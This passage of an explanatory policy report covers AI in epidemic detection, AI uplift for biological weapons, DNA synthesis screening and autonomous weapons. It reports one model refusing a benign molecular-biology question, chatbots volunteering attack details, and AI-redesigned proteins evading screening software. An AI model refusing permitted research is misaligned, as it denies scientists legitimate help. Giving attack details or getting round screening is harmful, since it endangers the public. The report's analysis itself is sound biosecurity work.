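The last row is hypothetical, but it shows where more capable AI could most improve detection. The amount of sequencing needed is proportional to the number of reads from a virus that analysts require before they believe a result. An AI that could tell from 10 reads that an unfamiliar virus was probably dangerous, without raising many more false alarms, would help as much as a tenfold fall in the price of sequencing. The probes help more, but only with the viruses they target, and they may make a system less sensitive to unexpected ones.

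None of these improvements would have helped much in Mongbwalu. CASPER's sites are all in the United States, and a remote mining district in a conflict zone has few sewers to sample. Sequencing blood from the first unexplained deaths might have identified the Bundibugyo virus weeks earlier, because it wouldn't have depended on choosing the right test. But sequencing would have required equipment, trained staff and safe transport more than it required AI.

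### From the alert to the vaccine

Once an outbreak is known, forecasts can help responders decide where to send people and supplies. Ebengo and colleagues combined case records with anonymous mobile phone data to study how Ebola spread from three areas in eastern DR Congo. Between 10 May and 1 June, the number of health zones with confirmed cases rose by 12. A model based on people's movements predicted almost perfectly which zones would be affected and did better than models that used population alone, according to UA.News' *Mobility data predicted spread of Bundibugyo virus in DR Congo*. The study came out in November, so it tested the model on past events and did not guide the response. The model's advantage came from the phone data, which a more capable model would also have needed.

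Responders may be unable to act on even an excellent forecast. In August, according to Nibramich, WHO officials said that contact tracers hadn't been monitoring 60 to 70% of the people who became new Ebola cases. Health workers were unpaid, protective equipment was scarce, and armed conflict cut off some communities. In allAfrica's *DR Congo's Ebola Outbreak Has the Potential to Become a Global Pandemic*, an epidemiologist who worked on Sierra Leone's 2014–2016 outbreak also cites slow public health measures and a lack of trust. He blames the late diagnosis largely on a shortage of suitable test kits.

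Scientists can design a PCR test quickly once they have a genome. German researchers designed a COVID-19 test within days in January 2020. The United States then lost several weeks because a component of its government's test kits was faulty. AI could check designs against thousands of related genomes, but people must still validate the test and manufacture it correctly.

The same is true of vaccines. Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was released. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of those days.

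That calculation understates what AI could do for less familiar viruses. Moderna could work so fast because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target. The Bundibugyo virus caused its first known outbreak in 2007 and still has no approved vaccine or treatment. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer ones propose antibodies that should bind to it. More capable AI might do years of this groundwork in advance for many virus families and pick better vaccine and drug candidates, so that fewer fail in trials.

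The trials are harder to shorten. For their COVID-19 vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 43,000 volunteers and then had to wait for 170 of them to fall ill. The wait depended on how fast the virus was spreading, not on how intelligent the researchers were. Regulators also need time to see whether side effects appear. Factories take months to build and equip, and when doses are scarce, the countries with factories tend to vaccinate their own people first. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

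### When rivals hold the data

Rivalry should hinder the initial detection of an epidemic less than the steps that follow. A country can look for epidemics abroad by testing waste from arriving aircraft, without asking a foreign government's permission, and several independent monitoring networks are harder to deceive than one. But pooled waste from many flights doesn't reveal where an outbreak began or how severe the disease is. Scientists also need genomes and samples from patients to develop tests and treatments, and those usually have to come from the country where people are falling ill.

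Countries have reasons to withhold virus samples and information about outbreaks. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Countries that report outbreaks also risk travel bans. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. In January 2020, Chinese government laboratories had the genome of the COVID-19 virus for more than a week before it became public.

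A treaty is supposed to change these incentives. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contested part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequences, and in return receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains.

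Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Without enforceable contracts, developing countries could hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. After another session in November, the governments said they aimed to have the annex ready for May 2027, a year later than planned, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

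AI probably makes this bargain harder. As companies become able to do more with a sequence alone, they need the physical sample less, and a country gives away more by publishing the sequence without a contract. If a few American and Chinese companies held the only systems able to turn a genome into a good antibody within days, other countries might demand access to those systems as well as to the medicines. Publishing sequences also carries a security risk, because the same data and tools could help someone make a weapon.

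The United States, which has the strongest AI, is no longer negotiating the agreement. In January 2025, President Trump ordered it to stop negotiating and to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Technical cooperation can still continue after a country leaves. Argentina also announced in 2025 that it would leave, but PAHO's *Argentina Strengthens Epidemic Intelligence with Training on New Version of EIOS* (2025) reports that its health ministry's staff were training on the system that December. American scientists also still publish data that anyone can use, including the 1.3 trillion reads released by CASPER.

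Public sequencing reads partly address distrust, since a suspicious government can run its own software on them instead of relying on a rival's conclusions. However, it still cannot tell whether the rival has left out samples or invented some. Distrust would be most dangerous if the software flagged an engineered virus, because a government that already suspected its rival of developing biological weapons might take the alert as evidence of an attack. Yet only one of the Nucleic Acid Observatory's 14 early alerts was a genuine find, and it was a known HIV-derived sequence of a kind researchers routinely use as a laboratory tool.

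## How AI could make biological weapons easier to build

The tools that could turn a virus's genome into a vaccine could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. To carry out a biological attack, a person or group has to want to do it, know how to do it, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release what they made. AI helps much more with some of these than with others.

| Stage | What AI could change | What stays hard |
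|---|---|---|
| Intent | an attack may seem achievable to more people | most people don't want to do it |
| Knowledge | finds, explains and combines published science | telling good advice from bad |
| Materials | helps plan what a project needs | cost, facilities and suppliers' checks |
| Laboratory skill | gives instructions and suggests why an experiment failed | manual skill, judgement and months of work |
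| Release | helps with planning | engineering and testing |

Biological attacks are rare mainly because few people have both the motive and the training. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may still be many malicious people, and that if AI gives them the skill to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will use it. An AI system could in theory supply the motive too, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that one has started a biological weapons project.

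The number of steps needed to build a biological weapon also makes success less likely. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. But improvements at each step multiply too, so the danger depends heavily on how many steps AI makes easier. If AI raised the chance to 70% at three of the seven steps, the whole plan would succeed 2.1% of the time instead of 0.8%. Raising it to 70% at all seven would bring the success rate to 8.2%, about ten times the original.

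### What the tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Its makers, who include the non-profit SecureBio, chose problems that a web search won't solve. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

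Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They measured uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

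These results are less dramatic than they sound. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI were still usually wrong. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The novices also didn't use the models to their full ability. With AI they scored 28% on the virology test, while o3, one of the models available to them, had scored 43.8% without human help.

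### What happened in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do physical lab work. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

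The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
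| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the core tasks, by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive but not statistically significant trend.

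Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect from the models of that summer, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

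The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying their results from one to the next. A beginner who completed all five tasks would still have been far from having a weapon.

### How both results can be true

Experts write the test questions, so they describe the problem in technical terms and include the details that matter. Beginners often don't know which details to give a model, or can't tell when its answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

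Laboratory work also includes skills that are easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as keeping a sample clean or recognising healthy cells. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Real experiments produce messier evidence than most AI tests include. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, notes that existing tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

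Poor lab technique explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, joining pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the other 31 had failed at a planning step that they could have done entirely on a computer, often after bad advice from a model.

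If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could produce a noticeable gain.

### How far the results apply to newer models

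Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants and are better at handling badly worded questions. The 1.4-fold estimate is therefore probably too low for current models, though nobody knows by how much. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst case.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that large weaknesses remain. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave leading models the records of 20 real research projects, each up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The models interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so better prompting or training might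 close part of the gap quickly. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it six months later, when the developers were already selling newer models. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities and had a researcher on the trial, notes that studies this thorough often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so people can now download models that are probably at least as capable as those in the trial.

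### Novices, trained groups and states

The trial is about novices, who have the most to learn. People with scientific training can ask better questions, recognise bad answers and do the physical work. Suppose a trained group has a 90% chance at five of the seven steps and a 50% chance at the two outside its expertise. It would succeed 15% of the time. If AI raised its chance at those two steps to 70%, it would succeed 29% of the time. If AI raised novices from 50% to 70% at all seven steps, their chance of success would rise by only about seven percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show why modest help for experts could matter more than extensive help for beginners.

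History also suggests that training matters but doesn't guarantee success. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several university-trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon and killed people with nerve gas instead. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, came from a scientist at an army laboratory who already had the skills and the material.

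AI is also starting to do work that would help experts more than novices. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes two examples. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If laboratories needed less and less human work, the need for manual skill would protect the public less than it does now.

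States can already hire experts and build laboratories, so AI probably adds least to their basic ability. But it could speed up their projects and let smaller teams do the work, which would make a secret programme harder for spies to find. It might also weaken one reason for restraint, which is that an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. A government that could design and produce a vaccine quickly might think its own population was safe.

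AI developers also define dangerous capabilities by whom a model could help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. Anthropic's 2025 policy separated help for people with basic scientific training from help for state programmes. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Anthropic based its decision partly on its own trials, in which novices using Claude made better plans for acquiring biological weapons.

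The three companies took these steps as precautions, and none claimed to have shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model. The limited evidence supports taking such precautions. If the companies waited for a conclusive laboratory trial, they would release several generations of models first.

### Safeguards on the models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biological questions and run separate filters that block some conversations, but information that worries experts still gets through. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman recalls a chatbot that volunteered details of an attack he hadn't asked about. Its developer then added protections, which he thought were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers repeat public information and don't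 enable real-world harm. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Stricter filters also block harmless research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a biologist asking several models how a common technique removes human material from patient samples before sequencing. Doctors use the technique to find unknown infections, so it is part of the defence against epidemics. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, one of them for five cents, and an expert graded the best of their answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5.

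Competition makes this problem worse because a company that blocks more questions may lose scientists to a rival that blocks fewer, and a malicious user needs only one capable model without effective safeguards. A new developer therefore does little to reduce the danger by being careful, but can undo much of the others' work by being careless. Publishing a model's weights can also undo that work, even if the developer is careful, because users can remove the safeguards.

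Developers could withhold some biological data when they train a model. The makers of Evo 2, an open model that writes genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This protects against casual misuse, but a capable group could train the model further on those genomes, which are public. Restricting access to them would be more effective, but it would hamper the scientists who need them to recognise outbreaks and design vaccines. The case for restrictions is probably strongest for new data on what makes a pathogen more dangerous, since few researchers need it and much of it doesn't yet exist.

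### Checking orders for DNA

Even with advice from AI, an attacker may need to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), American companies voluntarily developed such screening in the mid-2000s, after researchers showed in 2002 that they could build a virus from chemically made DNA.

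AI has already exposed a weakness in this screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different but they might still work. Some of the redesigned sequences got past the suppliers' software. The team ran the tests only on computers and didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous. It warned the software makers, who released fixes before the paper came out. The fixes closed most of the gap, but the makers will have to keep testing and updating the software as design tools improve.

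A better screener would judge a sequence by what it does instead of what it resembles. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that American rules were due to move in that direction on 13 October 2026, although the government hadn't issued the promised guidance.

Three weeks later, the White House replaced those rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of genetic code, using software that a government institute has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside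 a laboratory must block any job that hasn't passed screening by verified software.

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them can skip the checks and charge less. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a letter asking for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, since it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

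An American screening law wouldn't cover every supplier abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty to keep their access to American customers. Screening is therefore one of the few defences here that could spread between rival countries whose governments distrust each other. The incentive would be weak for suppliers that sell mainly at home, and it could disappear if the United States and China cut more of their trade in biotechnology.

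*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and a further target of 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both targets were met, some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at RAND say that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining limits on access, screening, detection of misuse and deterrence. An attacker who got past one of these safeguards would still have to get past the others.

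### Suspicion between states

These safeguards would do little to stop a government, which could train its own models and make its own DNA. The main legal restraint on states is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Nearly every country has joined, promising never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

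The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later showed that the victims had been downwind of a military plant. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, said after he defected that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States also had a secret programme. The Americans had given theirs up in 1969, but there was no inspection system that could have proved it.

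Inspections wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a weapons programme can start from a sample too small to find. United Nations inspectors had extraordinary powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but they still needed four years to get the government to admit that it had developed biological weapons.

Without inspectors, accusations between rivals can go unresolved. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and filed a complaint with the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States denied the accusation. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate, and the other three permanent members voted against it.

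Advanced AI would give states more reasons to suspect each other of building biological weapons. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. To prevent such help, researchers have to study what dangerous help a model could give. If a rival country opened a similar lab and kept its results secret, British intelligence might struggle to tell whether that country was preparing a defence or a weapon. A government that suspected a weapon might begin its own secret research, which would seem to confirm the other side's fears.

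An actual outbreak would be even harder to interpret. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, that AI could help design pathogens investigators can't trace with existing methods. The commission also thinks AI can improve those methods. But a government accused of an attack would have little reason to trust its accuser's AI, even if its conclusion were correct, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no independent laboratory with the authority to check that conclusion.

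## Autonomous weapons

Nearly every government has at least promised not to build biological weapons, but governments have made no such promise about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Armies also have far more use for autonomous weapons than for biological ones, which makes a ban harder to agree on.

### How an autonomous weapon works

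Suppose a soldier launches a drone to hunt tanks. Its cameras scan the ground, and software compares each object with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. If several objects match, the software picks one, and the drone dives at it. The soldier has set the profile, the area and the time limit, but may not know which vehicle the drone will hit, or exactly when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, such as older anti-radar drones, which fly towards a radar signal of a listed type.

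Classifying objects is harder than test scores suggest, because military targets are often rare. In an area with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, software that recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for targets would flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. About half of its attacks would then be on civilian vehicles.

The laws of war also require more than recognising a tank. An attacker must avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain and take feasible precautions. A soldier might hold fire because a tank has stopped beside a school or its crew is trying to surrender, but an autonomous weapon's target profile may not account for either situation.

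People can hand over some of these steps and keep others:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | finds the target, aims and fires | keeps the aircraft stable | many small drones in Ukraine |
| Automatic final approach | picks the target | follows and hits it, even without a radio link | Ukrainian drones with guidance modules |
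| Approval | accepts or rejects each target | finds and proposes targets | AI targeting systems |
| Supervision | watches and can stop an attack | selects and attacks | Patriot air defence in automatic mode |
| Full autonomy | sets the area and type of target | selects and attacks | anti-radar drones |

Human supervision protects people poorly when supervisors have only seconds to intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries with human crews mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot both down, killing three people.

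### What armies are using

AI-assisted weapons have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Such weapons range from drones that steer themselves to drones that choose their own targets. Activists quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but aren't yet widespread. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Video of a strike usually can't show this, because a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a program is steering it.

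The best-documented use is in Ukraine, where some drones fly the final approach to their target automatically. Both armies jam radio signals, so pilots often lose contact with a drone just before it hits. With a guidance module, the pilot marks a target and the drone completes the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but the military appeal is clear, because an army that needs about 670 drones to hit 100 targets at a 15% success rate needs only about 130 at 75%.

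Other cases are closer to full autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would drop its bombs. How much control the soldiers kept depends on what else was in that area.

Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can find and select targets by itself. This claim comes from Russia's enemy and concerns only what the drone can do, so it doesn't show that a V2U has killed anyone without a person choosing the target. Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU para regular el uso* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has documented tests and possible uses of autonomous weapons in several conflicts, especially in Ukraine.

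There is good evidence of deadly drone attacks in Sudan but little evidence that the drones were autonomous. In September 2025 a drone killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, which the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces were besieging. Most reporting from that year describes drones that people piloted or sent to fixed coordinates.

The best-known examples from the Middle East are targeting systems, which propose targets for people to approve. Israel and the United States have used them for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based largely on the Guardian's coverage. These systems aren't autonomous weapons if people actually check the targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza, while the Israeli military said its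 analysts verified each one independently. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. People could check targets carefully at that pace if many shared the work, but with few reviewers, approval could be close to automatic.

### How these weapons could make war more likely

In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly listed its worries about autonomous weapons in a resolution, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes the resolution.

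The threshold for using force could fall because leaders who send machines don't have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) found in survey experiments that Americans were more willing to support the use of force when it involved drones. The surveys concerned remotely piloted drones, but autonomy would add to the effect by removing the need to keep pilots and communications equipment near the front. The findings suggest that public opinion would restrain governments less, but they can't show that a government would start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

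Autonomy would also let armies use cheap drones in much larger numbers. Ukraine already makes millions of drones a year, and a pilot can usually fly only one at a time. If the drones flew themselves, the main limits would be factory capacity and the supply of explosives. Large numbers of cheap drones don't necessarily favour the aggressor, since Ukraine has used them to hold off a larger army. The danger is greatest where a surprise attack by thousands of small drones could destroy aircraft or radars before the other side was ready.

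The same low prices also help armed groups. The UN human rights office warned before the November talks that weapons that target people could become increasingly easy for militias and criminals to get, Anews reports. A group that can already buy drones needs only software, which is easier to copy than a missile and harder to stop at a border. One group could do much less damage with a drone than with an engineered virus, because a drone doesn't multiply, but far more groups could manage the engineering.

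Rival systems may also react to each other in ways neither side intended. In 2011, for example, one bookseller's program on Amazon kept the price of a biology textbook at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and they passed $23 million before anyone noticed. Either rule would have been harmless alongside a human competitor.

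An army can test its own systems against one another, but not against a rival's secret software. The number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of rivals. If two rivals each have ten kinds of autonomous system, there are 100 possible pairings. With five such rivals, there are 1,000.

When an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, it is often unclear who is responsible. The soldier who launched a drone may not have chosen the people it killed, and the programmer may not have known where it would be used. A government could exploit this uncertainty by calling a deliberate attack a malfunction to escape the consequences. But after a real accident, the same explanation might let both sides back down, if the government that was attacked believed it.

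### How they could make war less likely or less deadly

Fewer soldiers die if machines take over the most dangerous work. An autonomous weapon also doesn't panic or take revenge, and it could wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. Better sensors might make individual strikes more precise.

Precision reduces total harm only if armies don't respond by attacking more often. If each strike harms half as many civilians but an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian harm rises by 50%. The scale of the bombing in Gaza and Iran is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although nobody knows how many strikes Israel and the United States would have carried out without AI.

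A third possible benefit is restraint after a loss. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Teams made up largely of people with military or other security experience managed a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Some teams lost a manned aircraft and others lost a drone, but the scenario was otherwise the same. Teams that lost a manned aircraft tended to retaliate with force, for example against the missile site responsible, while those that lost a drone usually chose milder responses.

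Real crises have followed a similar pattern. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, within a week, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Other things had changed between the two incidents, so the comparison supports Lin-Greenberg's result but doesn't prove it.

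But restraint after each loss doesn't guarantee fewer wars, because leaders may send drones where they wouldn't risk a crew, and opponents may shoot at them more readily. Suppose an incident involving a drone is only a third as likely to escalate as one involving a crew. The overall risk of escalation would then fall by a third if drones caused twice as many incidents, but rise by a third if they caused four times as many. Nobody has measured the increase in incidents well enough to say which is more realistic.

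Lin-Greenberg's drones also had human pilots. His games show how people respond when nobody dies, but not what happens when machines decide to shoot. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from RAND, explored this in a wargame set in a future where AI and autonomous systems are widespread. The United States, Japan and South Korea faced China and North Korea. Machines responded with force to an unexpected event, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to an escalation the players hadn't intended.

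Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. A rival can see troops moving to a border but may not notice a change in software, so the switch could make an accident more likely without deterring anyone. Wong and colleagues also suggest that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones. That fits Lin-Greenberg's result, since a government that would hardly react to losing its drones can't make a convincing threat by deploying them.

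Both studies are older than today's AI. RAND's is also a single game, so it can show that machines might escalate a crisis by accident but not how often they would. Together, they suggest that using aircraft with no people on board can calm a crisis, but letting machines decide when to fire can make it worse. Armies could in principle get the calming effect without the added danger by having pilots control the aircraft remotely. Jamming makes that difficult, although both sides in Ukraine also have pilots fly drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't block.

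### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons, and one bans blinding lasers. The parties agreed to that ban in 1995, before armies depended on such lasers. Autonomous weapons are much more valuable to the states that have them than blinding lasers were.

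The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that every other country accepts (Human Rights Watch, 2025). If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. The advantage of consensus is that the major military powers take part, because they know nobody can outvote them.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended much as the latest one did. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022.

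The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority instead. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Each year, the full assembly votes a few weeks after the committee.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
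| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has barely changed, but the opposition has become more powerful. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in December 2024. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them. China abstained. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* says China has kept up a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among the countries calling for new law, but only on the use of these weapons, which would leave China free to develop them.

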